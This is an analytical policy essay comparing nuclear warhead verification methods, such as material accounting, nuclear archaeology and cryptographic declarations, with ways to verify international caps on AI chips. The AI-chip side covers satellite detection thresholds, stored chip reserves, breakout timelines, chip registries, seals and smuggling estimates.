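Inspectors could also check whether a state had declared all its warheads by accounting for the material inside them. Every warhead needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and producing either is hard to conceal. Fetter and Rusek wrote that American intelligence had identified the production facilities of nine countries, from the Soviet Union to Iran, before those countries made significant quantities. If inspectors knew how much material a state had ever produced, they could subtract what it had declared and what it had used up. The remainder would limit the number of warheads it could have hidden.

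The United States published such an account of its plutonium in 1996. It had produced or acquired 111.4 metric tons, held 99.5 tons and had lost or used an estimated 9.1 tons in tests, waste and other ways. That left

111.4 − 99.5 − 9.1 = 2.8 tons

2.8 tons is enough for 700 warheads if each uses 4 kg, as Fetter assumed. Nothing indicated that any of the material had been lost or stolen. Fetter attributed the difference to errors in measurement and records, overestimates of what the reactors had made, and underestimates of what had gone into waste. But the owner had compiled this account with full access to its own plants and files, so a foreign inspector could hardly expect to produce a more accurate one.

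Fetter doubted that inspectors could confirm total production to better than 5 or 10 percent. The table shows how many warheads a 5 percent error would represent, based on his estimates of military stocks in the mid-1990s and an assumed 4 kg of plutonium or 12 kg of uranium-235 per warhead.

| Country | Plutonium (tons) | Highly enriched uranium (tons) | Possible warheads | 5% of that number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
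| Russia | 120 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| United States | 100 | 700 | 90,000 | 4,500 |
| France | 6 | 15 | 3,000 | 150 |
| China | 3 | 15 | 2,000 | 100 |

For Russia, a 5 percent error is almost as large as its entire present arsenal.

Production records are the main evidence, and a state can falsify them. Experts can test the age of paper and ink, but even a genuine document may be wrong. Soviet plant managers, for example, worked under quotas and may have understated output in good years to save the surplus for bad ones.

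A technique called nuclear archaeology lets inspectors check plutonium production without relying on the owner's files. Plutonium forms when uranium-238 in a reactor absorbs neutrons. Neutrons also gradually change the isotopes in the reactor's permanent parts, such as its graphite blocks. Inspectors can measure those isotopes, calculate the reactor's lifetime energy output and estimate how much plutonium it made. Fetter put the uncertainty at perhaps 10 percent. For Russia's 120 tons, that would be 12 tons, enough for 3,000 warheads, although errors at different reactors might partly cancel out. The method fails if the owner has already dismantled the reactor.

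For uranium, inspectors could examine what the enrichment plants left behind. About 1,000 kg of natural uranium yields 5 kg of weapon-grade material and 995 kg of depleted uranium, which plants usually store on site. The composition of the depleted uranium can confirm the plants' records, unless the state has hidden it or turned it into ballast or bullets.

South Africa is the best test of these methods. It built six bombs in the 1980s, dismantled them in secret and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. After President de Klerk revealed the program in 1993, the International Atomic Energy Agency could visit any relevant site, interview former staff and study the enrichment plant's handwritten logs. The agency concluded that production was consistent with South Africa's declaration to within 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, the amount it considers enough for one weapon.

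But more uranium-235 appeared to have entered the plant than had left it, because the operators had kept poor records of the depleted uranium. Testing the 370 tons of depleted uranium, stored in about 600 cylinders, would have greatly reduced the uncertainty, but the agency decided it was not worth the cost. South Africa had made only a few hundred kilograms of weapon material and had little reason to cheat. Fetter asked how the agency would cope with stockpiles a thousand times larger.

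### Declarations in cryptographic form

A complete list of warheads and their locations would help an attacker or a thief, so states are reluctant to share one. With cryptography, a state can fix the contents of its list now and reveal them later, a little at a time. Fuller traces the idea to JASON's 1990 proposal for encrypted lists of deployed weapons.

The basic tool is a hash function, which turns any record into a short string of characters called a hash. Nobody can feasibly work out the record from its hash, and changing even one character of the record produces a different hash. The owner first gives the other side the hash, known as a commitment. When the owner later reveals the record, the other side hashes it and checks that the result matches the commitment.

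Hashing alone does not protect a short record. If a list covered 3,000 serial numbers and 50 sites, a computer could quickly hash all 150,000 combinations and see which ones matched. The owner therefore adds a long secret random number to each entry before hashing it.

In Fuller's version, the owner hands over a numbered list that gives each warhead's type openly and its location in encrypted form. Inspectors choose a missile to visit, check that its warheads match entries on the list, then tag the warheads and add the tag numbers to the list. Fuller complained that the idea had never received the attention it deserved.

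Pomper and colleagues developed the idea much further in 2022. They proposed that each country commit to the full history of every warhead and then to each new event. Russia's military already kept a "passport" for each warhead, which recorded every movement, repair and change of custody. The passports were on paper until American and Russian experts jointly designed a computer system to replace them. The Pentagon has a similar database.

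The other side could later challenge individual entries. For example, the United States might ask when a particular warhead passed from the factory to the Russian military. Russia would reveal the date, and the United States would check it against the commitment and its satellite records of shipments from the factory. The answer would concern only past events. Russia had previously told the United States the dates of warhead shipments 30 days after they happened, under a program to improve warhead security.

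The owner can reveal one entry without the others by using a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes in pairs until only one remains. With four entries, the owner hashes each one, combines the four hashes into two and the two into one, and commits to that final hash. To open the first entry, the owner reveals that entry with its random number, the hash of the second entry, and the combined hash of the third and fourth. The other side can then recompute the final hash without seeing the other three entries.

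*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes a working prototype that uses an American and a Russian hash function together, so neither country has to trust the other's. The prototype also adds a zero-knowledge proof to each update.

| Stage | What the other side receives | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A warhead moves or undergoes work | A commitment, and a proof that the update follows the treaty's rules | Every field, and which warhead it concerns |
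| Challenge | The requested fields, such as location and operation | The remaining fields |
| Challenge to the link between updates | The hash of the warhead's previous update | The rest of its history |

The rules specify, for example, how long a journey may take and where warheads may be dismantled. Suppose a train carrying a Russian warhead is due within 80 hours and a blizzard delays it by a day. Russia cannot produce the normal proof, so it must declare an exception and explain it. The United States can accept the explanation or take the matter to the treaty's commission.

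Creating a proof took about 37 minutes on the test computer, and checking it took less than 25 milliseconds. Perry considered a treaty with up to 10,000 updates a day. At that speed, the treaty would require about 260 such computers running around the clock, which a government could easily afford.

Each proof compares one update with the one before it, so it cannot establish how many warheads exist. A cap on the total would require the owner to disclose or prove that number separately.

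More seriously, an owner can commit to a false list. If the state with 400 hidden warheads never enters them in its database, the hashes will still match, the proofs will be valid, and the state can answer every challenge truthfully. A commitment prevents the owner from later changing a list of warheads or AI chips, but it cannot show that the list was complete.

Pomper and colleagues acknowledge that this is the most important risk in their design, but reply that the owner would need a second inventory system for the hidden warheads and would find it harder to keep track of its own arsenal. Satellites might also detect a shipment that matches no passport. These arguments are persuasive for large numbers of warheads moving through normal depots, but much weaker for a few hundred that were hidden before the first declaration and have stayed in one place. Perry expects the system to work alongside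 inspections.

### How much confidence is attainable

The most thorough public study of the problem is *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), by a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences. It concluded that available procedures and technology could verify declared stockpiles, including stored and shorter-range warheads, with high confidence. In its summary, the publisher called this result more optimistic than most specialists might have expected. But the committee considered hidden weapons and secret production the largest challenge.

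Fetter and Rusek estimate in their summary of the study that China might confidently hide enough material for tens of weapons, and Russia enough for hundreds. The Russian figure is far lower than the thousands that accounting errors alone could conceal, probably because a cheater cannot count on every error favoring it and also has to worry about satellites, informants and inconsistent records.

Fuller reached a similar conclusion. He thought it "quite feasible" to confirm the dismantlement of declared warheads, but called the baseline count arguably the most significant challenge. He suggested that strong international enforcement against cheating might be the best answer to warheads hidden at undeclared sites, though he admitted this would be politically difficult. Bunn also thought it impossible to rule out hidden stockpiles absolutely, but he was somewhat more hopeful that exchanging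 data at many points in the lives of warheads and their materials could build good confidence over time.

Three hundred hidden warheads would add about 6 percent to Russia's current total but 30 percent to an arsenal limited to 1,000 warheads of all kinds.

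## How visible stored AI chips are and how soon they could be used

AI developers train models in data centers, buildings full of specialized chips that can work on one calculation for months. A compute cap would limit the chips a party may hold or use. Because chips differ in speed, researchers often count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match their performance. Epoch AI, a research group that catalogs AI data centers, bases the conversion on the H100's peak speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second.

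Chips in a warehouse would escape a cap that covered only installed chips. The danger would depend on whether anyone could see them and how soon they could be put to use.

### How satellites find a data center

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory in satellite images. The chips give off so much heat that the building needs cooling units with large fans, on its roof or beside it. The site also has rows of backup generators and a substation that connects it to the grid. Infrared satellites may help too. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that a working data center may stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because its chips run and need cooling constantly. But they doubt that satellites can tell an AI data center from one used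 for other computing.

All these signs come from supplying chips with electricity and removing their heat. A chip in a crate uses no electricity and gives off no heat, so a warehouse full of chips can look like any other warehouse. In this respect, stored chips are harder to find than plutonium warheads, which emit neutrons that a detector can pick up from tens of meters away.

### The 10-megawatt threshold

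Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* that outsiders would miss a running data center smaller than about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts (MW). They consider larger sites mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, mainly because of the change in cooling equipment.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Other buildings that have it |
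|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly very large buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small packaged units | 43 percent of US commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 chips fits into about 2,000 square meters. Only 3 percent of US commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a small building looks unusual. A 100-chip site fits in a 12-meter container with no distinctive equipment outside.

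The direct evidence for the threshold is thin and comes from one program, written by Joshua Clymer, that classifies satellite images. The program found every data center above 10 MW in its sample but missed four smaller ones, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the number of large sites it found. If there were 20, a program that normally missed one large site in ten would still have a 12 percent chance (0.9²⁰) of finding them all. Four misses are also too few to locate the lower limit of detection. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort, or an intelligence agency's methods, might find smaller sites.

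Some large data centers lack the usual visible signs. Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet according to Epoch AI one such building can house tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space. As of December 3, 2026, its catalog covered an estimated 46 percent of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. This figure doesn't measure how much satellites could find, because Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and often starts from news reports and company announcements, which a state hiding a data center would not supply.

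Electricity records give another clue, but a steady load of 10 MW could also come from a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. An owner can also generate power on site and stay out of the utility's records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found no published study of how often power monitoring misidentifies other computing as AI training.

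Deliberate concealment would make a site of any size harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could fully rule out a hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger one would be difficult to hide. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or images would reveal a site on the seabed. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to stronger measures, such as whistleblower programs and monitoring devices attached to chips.

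Sites below a threshold in megawatts can also hold more computing power each year, because newer chips do more with the same electricity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google site in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028. A 10 MW site would hold about 8,400 H100-equivalents at the first ratio and about 22,900 at the second.

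### A warehouse for 300,000 chips

Suppose a treaty caps each party at 100,000 installed H100s, and one party keeps another 300,000 in storage. Owners usually buy these chips already built into servers. According to Nvidia, its DGX H100 server holds eight and measures 356 × 482 × 897 mm, or about 0.154 cubic meters. The reserve would consist of

300,000 / 8 = 37,500 servers

with a total volume of about 5,800 cubic meters, equal to a cube 18 meters on each side.

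Servers take up much more room in their packaging. Nvidia gives the boxed size of a newer and slightly larger server, the DGX B300, as 1,065 × 711 × 1,178 mm. At that size, 37,500 boxes would fill about 33,000 cubic meters. On shelves three boxes high, they would cover about 10,500 square meters of floor, or perhaps 21,000 with aisles. They would weigh about 6,400 metric tons, based on the packaged weight in Nvidia's datasheet for the DGX H100 (2024).

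One large warehouse, about 145 meters on each side, would therefore be enough to store the chips. Running them would take about 60,000 square meters of data center by Koopmanschap and Barten's figure, plus cooling equipment and a power supply. The owner could also split the boxes among several ordinary warehouses. Trucks would have to deliver thousands of tons of equipment, but photographs of the trucks would not reveal their cargo, as was also true at Soviet warhead depots.

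### What the reserve would add to a training run

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for controlling AI. Two would ban any training run of more than 10²⁷ operations. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about a fifth of an H100's peak 8-bit speed. The capped fleet of 100,000 would reach that total in

10²⁷ / (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 25 million seconds ≈ 289 days

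With all 400,000 chips, the run would take about 72 days.

The difference of 217 days is also what the owner loses by keeping the reserve in storage. Stored chips can't train models, whereas a stored warhead can still deter an enemy. In one year, the 300,000 stored chips could have performed about 3.8 × 10²⁷ operations, enough for nearly four runs of this size.

The 72 days assume that all the stored chips start work at once. In reality the owner would have to install them first, while the capped fleet began the run alone. The whole run needs about 28.9 million chip-days of work. If the stored chips join after d days and the run ends after T days, then

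100,000 × d + 400,000 × (T − d) = 28.9 million

which gives T ≈ 72 + 0.75d.

| Days to install the reserve | Total length of the run |
|---|---|
| 0 | 72 days |
| 30 | 95 days |
| 90 | 140 days |
| 180 | 207 days |
| 289 | 289 days |

If the owner needed more than 289 days to install the reserve, it would not speed up this run, because the capped fleet would already have finished it. The calculation also assumes that the new chips can join a run in progress without slowing it down.

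### Finding power for stored chips

At one kilowatt per chip, the reserve would need 300 MW. It would probably need more, because a DGX H100 server can draw up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 37,500 of them could draw 383 MW. Epoch AI usually adds 14 percent for other computing equipment and another 20 to 40 percent for cooling and losses, which would bring the peak to roughly 520 to 610 MW. Even 300 MW is 30 times the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to find a site.

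Installation can be fast if a building with enough power and cooling is ready. Nvidia (2023) advertised a cluster of DGX H100 servers that "deploys in weeks", although a vendor has reason to be optimistic and the claim was not about 37,500 servers. Building the site takes much longer. Epoch AI finds that data centers come online in stages over months or years.

Companies already have chips waiting for electricity. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) describes internal Amazon emails obtained by Business Insider. Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion of Nvidia server racks in August 2026 and about $3 billion each month after that. Some of its American data centers lacked the power to switch them on, so it put racks in "intermediary" warehouses. One team complained that it had no clear forecast for installing them. Amazon replied that storing finished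 racks this way was "best business practice".

Wallstreetcn's *媒体爆料* (2026), a Chinese account of the same documents, adds that some buildings had room for more racks but not enough power. In West Texas, plumbers and electricians were so scarce that Amazon was paying for workers' housing for the two or three years before a project was finished.

The reports do not give the number of racks in storage at any one time. But Epoch AI estimates that servers and networks cost $26 billion per gigawatt, so 300 MW of them would cost about $7.8 billion. The deliveries Amazon expected in August and September alone were worth about as much. A cap on installed chips could therefore leave a large reserve uncounted from the day it took effect, even if nobody had meant to build one.

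An owner in a hurry can sometimes avoid a long wait for power. TechSpot reported that the AI company xAI started its Colossus 2 data center near Memphis, Tennessee, with gas turbines installed across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster. A government preparing to break a treaty could waive its own permits, but it would still need turbines, cooling equipment and electricians. Satellites can photograph such turbines, as they did at Colossus 2.

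### How quickly stored chips lose value

Stored chips fall behind newer ones. Nvidia lists an eight-chip B300 server at 72 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. If that figure is measured the same way as its usual H100 figure, each B300 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100. The B300 server uses about 1.4 times as much electricity as an H100 server, so it would do about 1.6 times as much work per kilowatt. An owner short of power would get more computing from it by installing new chips than by using the stored ones.

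Rental prices in 2026 show no collapse in the value of older chips. According to Wallstreetcn, the hourly rent for an Nvidia B200, the generation after the H100, rose from a low of $4.29 in January to $6.01 in October. A Goldman Sachs trader noted that the H100 and even the older A100 still commanded good rents. These prices are for chips that are already running, and they are high because such chips are scarce, so they do not show what a stored chip would sell for.

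Rental prices show how much income an owner with spare power gives up by leaving chips idle. At $6.01 an hour, 300,000 B200s would earn up to $15.8 billion a year before costs, though renting out so many extra chips would probably lower the price. An owner without spare power gives up no rent, since the chips could not run anyway. The power shortage therefore lowers the cost of keeping a reserve, but it also means the reserve would take longer to put to use.

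### Compared with loading warheads onto missiles

In February 2026, Gottemoeller told a Senate committee that Russia could take warheads out of storage and mount them "very rapidly", according to Breaking Defense (2026). Loading times in both countries vary widely with the delivery vehicle. The table's American figures come from the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* and from a report on loading more warheads that The Washington Times (2025) covered.

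| Reserve | What has to happen | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs and cruise missiles | Crews load bombers from stores at the same base | Days or weeks |
| Submarine warheads | Each submarine returns to port in turn | Many months |
| Extra warheads for Minuteman III missiles | Crews change the load at silo after silo | Three to four years |
| AI chips, with a powered building ready | Technicians install and connect the servers | Weeks, by Nvidia's account |
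| AI chips, with no building ready | The owner builds a site and its power supply | Two or three years, as in West Texas |

Stored chips, like stored warheads, can't be used until the equipment that receives them is ready. The Federation of American Scientists explains that New START's limit on launchers included empty ones to prevent a rapid breakout. A compute treaty could similarly limit the total power capacity of data centers, whether or not they contained chips. An empty hall built for 300 MW would need its cooling units and substation before the servers could run, so satellites could see the preparations while the chips were still in storage. The limit would have to fall over time, because each megawatt supports more computing as chips improve.

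A loaded warhead is ready for use at once, whereas newly installed chips need weeks to train a model. That delay gives other parties some time to respond. Once training ends, though, the breach is harder to undo than loading a warhead, because crews can take the warhead off its missile but nobody can reliably recall a trained model after its owner has copied it. In *Proving the Negative*, an article about the lessons of arms control for AI, Daley (2026) argues that an agreement that detects a banned training run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning".

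In the example, if installation took 30 days, the model would be finished 65 days after the last chip was connected. Satellites might detect the new site within that time, but the governments would still have to agree on what they had seen and decide how to respond.

### Many small sites

The owner could avoid a visible 300 MW site by dividing the reserve among 300 sites with 1,000 chips each. Each site would draw about 1 MW and look like a hospital or hotel from above. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that there are between 1,325 and 30,000 ordinary data centers of at least that size worldwide, so 300 more would not stand out.

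The danger of a single small site depends on the treaty's limit. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. At the speed assumed above, one site would need the following times to reach these limits.

| Chips at the site | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 289 days | 8 years | 792 years |
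| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |

No single site below the detection threshold could exceed a limit of 10²⁷ operations in a useful amount of time, but a site with 1,000 chips could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ in a month. Koopmanschap and Barten expect limits to fall because better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a dangerous capability. They conclude that as limits fall, finding hidden sites will be the first part of enforcement to fail.

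Small sites could also train a model together. Ansari lists such distributed training among the main threats to controls on computing power. If the 300 sites worked as efficiently as one, they would reach 10²⁷ operations in 96 days without using the declared fleet, so inspectors at the declared data centers would notice nothing unusual. If slow connections between the sites halved their useful speed, they would take 193 days, which is still faster than the capped fleet.

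But spreading the chips out creates more chances of discovery. If each site independently had a 1 percent chance of exposure during the run, the chance that at least one would come to light is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent

Using the chips at 300 small sites would require a building, a power supply and people who know about the site at each one. Storing them in a single warehouse requires far fewer people, so the reserve is hardest to discover before anyone uses it. If investigators found one small site, they would not necessarily find the other 299, and the remaining chips could continue the run with little loss of speed.

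### Counting installed chips or all chips

A cap on installed chips is easier to check, at least for large sites. Satellites can find most of these sites, and inspectors would not need to enter warehouses. Companies could keep buying servers before their buildings were ready, as Amazon does. Stored chips would also be slow to use for an owner with no spare power and no finished building.

These advantages disappear if the owner prepares. With an empty building ready, the stored chips could cut the run in the example from 289 days to about 95. With 300 small sites ready, satellites might never detect the chips at all. In both cases the reserve would be legal until the chips were installed, so another government that learned of the warehouse a year earlier would have no violation to report.

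Under a cap on all chips, an undeclared warehouse of them would be a violation. It could then be exposed through informants, sales records or intelligence work at any time while the chips stayed in storage, instead of only within a few weeks or months. A cap on all chips is therefore the better rule, especially if the limit on training is low enough for small sites to matter. Chip owners would probably also give up less than the United States and Russia would have under a cap on all warheads. Both countries valued their reserve warheads, whereas idle chips earn nothing and soon fall behind newer ones.

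Such a cap could still allow storage. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system in which every chip is in a monitored facility and inspectors confirm that some stay switched off. A treaty could also limit both installed chips and total chips, as New START did for launchers. If the limits were 100,000 installed and 150,000 in total, a party that installed its whole legal reserve at once would still need 193 days for the run. With no limit on the reserve, a party that had 300,000 chips in storage would need 72 days.

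The weakness of a total cap is that inspectors cannot check it by satellite. They could count the chips in a declared warehouse, but to learn whether there was also an undeclared one, they would need to know how many chips the party had acquired.

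## Counting AI chips through production records, registries and seals

To find out whether a party has an undeclared warehouse of chips, inspectors need to know how many chips it has ever acquired. Even a small percentage error in the equivalent total for Russia's plutonium and uranium could hide thousands of warheads. Chips may be easier to account for, because a few companies make them for sale and keep records of their customers.

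### A few factories

An AI chip combines a logic chip, which does the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Joining them takes a specialized step called advanced packaging. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic and dominates the packaging. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Most AI chips come from versions of one TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants can run, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary.

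With so few suppliers, inspectors can check one company's figures against another's. Suppose each chip needs six memory stacks and the memory companies deliver six million. The packaging plants should produce about a million chips, minus rejects. If they report only 700,000, inspectors would need an explanation for the other 1.8 million stacks.

Foreign companies also hold the production records for most countries' chips. A government that buys Nvidia chips can falsify its own inventory but not TSMC's accounts, whereas every record of Soviet warhead production was in the Soviet Union. This advantage is smaller if the United States is being inspected, because Nvidia is an American company, and it disappears for a country that makes its own chips.

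### What an inspector could look at

Anyone who buys an AI server can take it apart, so its owner has much less reason than a warhead's owner to hide the hardware from inspectors. Inspectors could read the serial numbers, open the case and switch the server on to measure its speed. They would not need an information barrier or a zero-knowledge protocol to confirm that an object is an AI chip.

The remaining secrets are who has the chips, where they are and what they are used for. Baker and colleagues consider declaring how chips are used much more sensitive than declaring who owns them, because a declaration of use would cover a company's AI models and algorithms. A list of sites could help an enemy choose targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. A list of customers would be commercially sensitive.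 Scher and colleagues expect some armies and intelligence agencies to resist monitoring, so their draft allows more automated checks and fewer visits by foreign inspectors at sensitive sites.

Stored chips hold less confidential data than running ones. A server still in its factory packaging has never held a customer's model or data, and an owner can remove the drives from a used server before inspectors arrive.

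### One server in a registry

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues contains most of what a chip registry would need. A server with eight chips would go through these steps:

1. Monitors at the factories track the chips through fabrication, packaging, testing and assembly. The manufacturer records each chip's serial number and the server that contains it.
2. At least 14 days before the server moves, the government responsible notifies the treaty's technical body, which must approve the transfer. Inspectors may watch it.
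3. The buyer installs the server or puts it in storage at a declared site. The government's register lists the location, type, quantity and available serial numbers of its chips, and it updates the register at least every 90 days.
4. Inspectors visit at short notice, pick servers at random from the register and compare the serial numbers. (The random choice comes from missile inspections, and the draft leaves such details open.)
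5. When the server breaks or becomes surplus, its chips still count as working chips until the technical body certifies their destruction.

Unlike a warhead taken off its missile under New START, an unplugged chip would therefore still count.

The entries also have to add up. Suppose sales records show that a party bought 410,000 chips, and it has certificates for the destruction of 10,000. It declares 100,000 installed and 50,000 in storage. That leaves

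410,000 − 10,000 − 100,000 − 50,000 = 250,000 chips

unaccounted for. Inspectors would not know where these chips were, but they would know that the party had to explain them.

This kind of subtraction has already raised suspicions about one company. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes press reports that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia found servers equivalent to about 86,000 chips when it checked Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved that the remaining 50,000 or so went to China.

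Inspectors can't rely on serial numbers printed on labels. In December 2024, the technology news outlet The Information reported that smugglers who learned of an upcoming inspection had copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attached them to other machines. Allen cited this investigation in written testimony to a US House committee. Inspectors could make this harder by switching on a sample of servers and having each chip sign a random message with a secret key built into the chip. That works only if the owner can't extract the key.

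### Location checks and chips in storage

One way to track a chip is to send it a message from a computer at a known site and time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. A chip in a crate has no power and cannot reply. A missing reply could therefore mean that the chip is in the declared warehouse, or that its owner is running it on an isolated network somewhere else.

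The US Congress is considering such checks in the Chip Security Act, which is meant to stop smuggling to China. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company attestations and location signals as possible methods under the bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately that it could implement them. Nvidia has not confirmed this.

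The Chip Security Act was still not law in early December 2026, but lawmakers were considering adding it to the annual defense bill. On December 3, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support for including a group of measures on chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The version of the act that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on covered chips. It applies to chips that are exported or already abroad, so it would create no record of chips that stay in the United States.

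Of the three methods, only inspections could confirm that a chip is in storage. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls only for "periodic" audits, which need not be random or at short notice. The smugglers who copied serial numbers had time to prepare because they knew inspectors were coming, which supports this objection.

A chip could also be built to stop working unless it regularly receives a new license. A chip taken out of storage would then be of little use without the licensing authority's approval. But existing chips lack a lock that could withstand a government's attempts to break it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developing robust controls of this general kind would take two to five years.

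Seals and cameras don't rely on any function of the chip itself. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote. They would be fairly easy to use at a chip warehouse. The 300,000 chips in the earlier example fit in one building, so inspectors could seal its doors and check a few of the servers inside instead of sealing all 37,500.

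The cameras would have to send out their pictures continuously. If inspectors only checked the seals every 90 days, the owner could empty the warehouse the day after a visit. In the earlier example, the training run would take 95 days, including 30 for installation, so the inspectors would return about five days before it ended.

Some idle chips will be in racks. If inspectors cannot tell what a group of chips is doing, the draft treaty requires the owner to switch them off and inspectors to verify continually that they stay off. Electricity meters would help, because running even 1 percent of the 300,000 chips would add about 3 megawatts to a load that should be close to zero.

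None of these measures would physically stop an owner from breaking the seals on camera. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification detects secret violations but does not prevent open ones. They rely on other governments to respond to open violations with sanctions or stronger action.

### Chips sold before a treaty

A registry that began with new chips would miss the millions already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from Epoch AI that link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, or 78 percent, to particular companies. Of the rest, 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners as a group and 3.36 million to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think that most of these are traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. (These figures are probably in H100-equivalents,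 because Epoch AI gives almost the same world total in that unit.)

Koopmanschap and Barten write that Epoch AI "traced" the 15.7 million, but Epoch AI mostly divided Nvidia's sales among customers, using the company's financial statements and analysts' estimates, rather than following individual chips. Microsoft, for example, accounted for an estimated 21 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025, so Epoch AI credits it with about that share of the chips, plus 3 to 6 percent more because large buyers pay lower prices. This is a reasonable way to study the industry, but it cannot show that any particular chip is where its owner says it is, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not try to establish the chips' locations.

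Small percentage errors matter for chips, as they did for plutonium. In April 2026 Epoch AI corrected a double count of some of Oracle's chips that had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent. That is as many chips as Koopmanschap and Barten expected to remain unaccounted for, and more than three times the reserve in the warehouse example.

A treaty organization could count chips much better than Epoch AI can, because it could demand invoices. Scher and colleagues want chip companies, server makers and distributors to provide sales records for the previous few years. Unlike an estimate of plutonium production, an invoice gives a whole number of identifiable objects, and the buyer's records should match it.

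These records would still miss two kinds of stock. Epoch AI's ownership totals exclude Nvidia's own inventory, which was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, or about 30 percent of a recent quarter's sales. A registry of finished chips would also miss stockpiled parts. A logic chip and its memory stacks can be stored separately until someone packages them together, much as the plutonium cores of dismantled American warheads remain in storage but are not counted as warheads. Scher and colleagues would monitor logic and memory production, and would allow a limit on annual AI chip production to prevent stockpiling. Neither measure would reveal parts made before the treaty.

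New production may eventually make the old stock less important. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024. But Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world total. A hidden reserve of 300,000 chips would be just as powerful even if the declared stock doubled.

### Smuggling and Chinese production

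Chips in China are the hardest to count through sales records, because the country buys some through smugglers and makes others itself. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI reached this figure using two estimates. The first started from publicly alleged cases, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. In the largest, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending servers worth $2.5 billion to a front company that passed most of them on to China. According to the indictment, the front company could not have stored or used so many servers itself. Adjusting for unreported cases and doubtful allegations gave a median of about 530,000. The second estimate multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sold,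 and gave about 700,000.

Both methods depend heavily on guesses. Epoch AI assumed that investigators had detected between 10 and 80 percent of the diverted chips, so its estimate of the total could range from 1.25 to 10 times the number detected.

The table compares the smuggled chips with China's other supplies. The second row is the 1.12 million attributed to Chinese owners minus the first row.

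| Source of China's AI chips through 2025 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Nvidia chips bought legally | 400,000 |
| Chinese chips and other legal purchases | About 720,000 |
| Smuggled chips, central estimate | 660,000 |
| Smuggled chips, 90 percent interval | 290,000–1.6 million |

Suppose China joined a treaty and declared only the chips in the first two rows. Inspectors would have good reason to think the declaration was incomplete, but they could not tell whether 290,000 or 1.6 million chips were missing. The difference is more than four times the example reserve.

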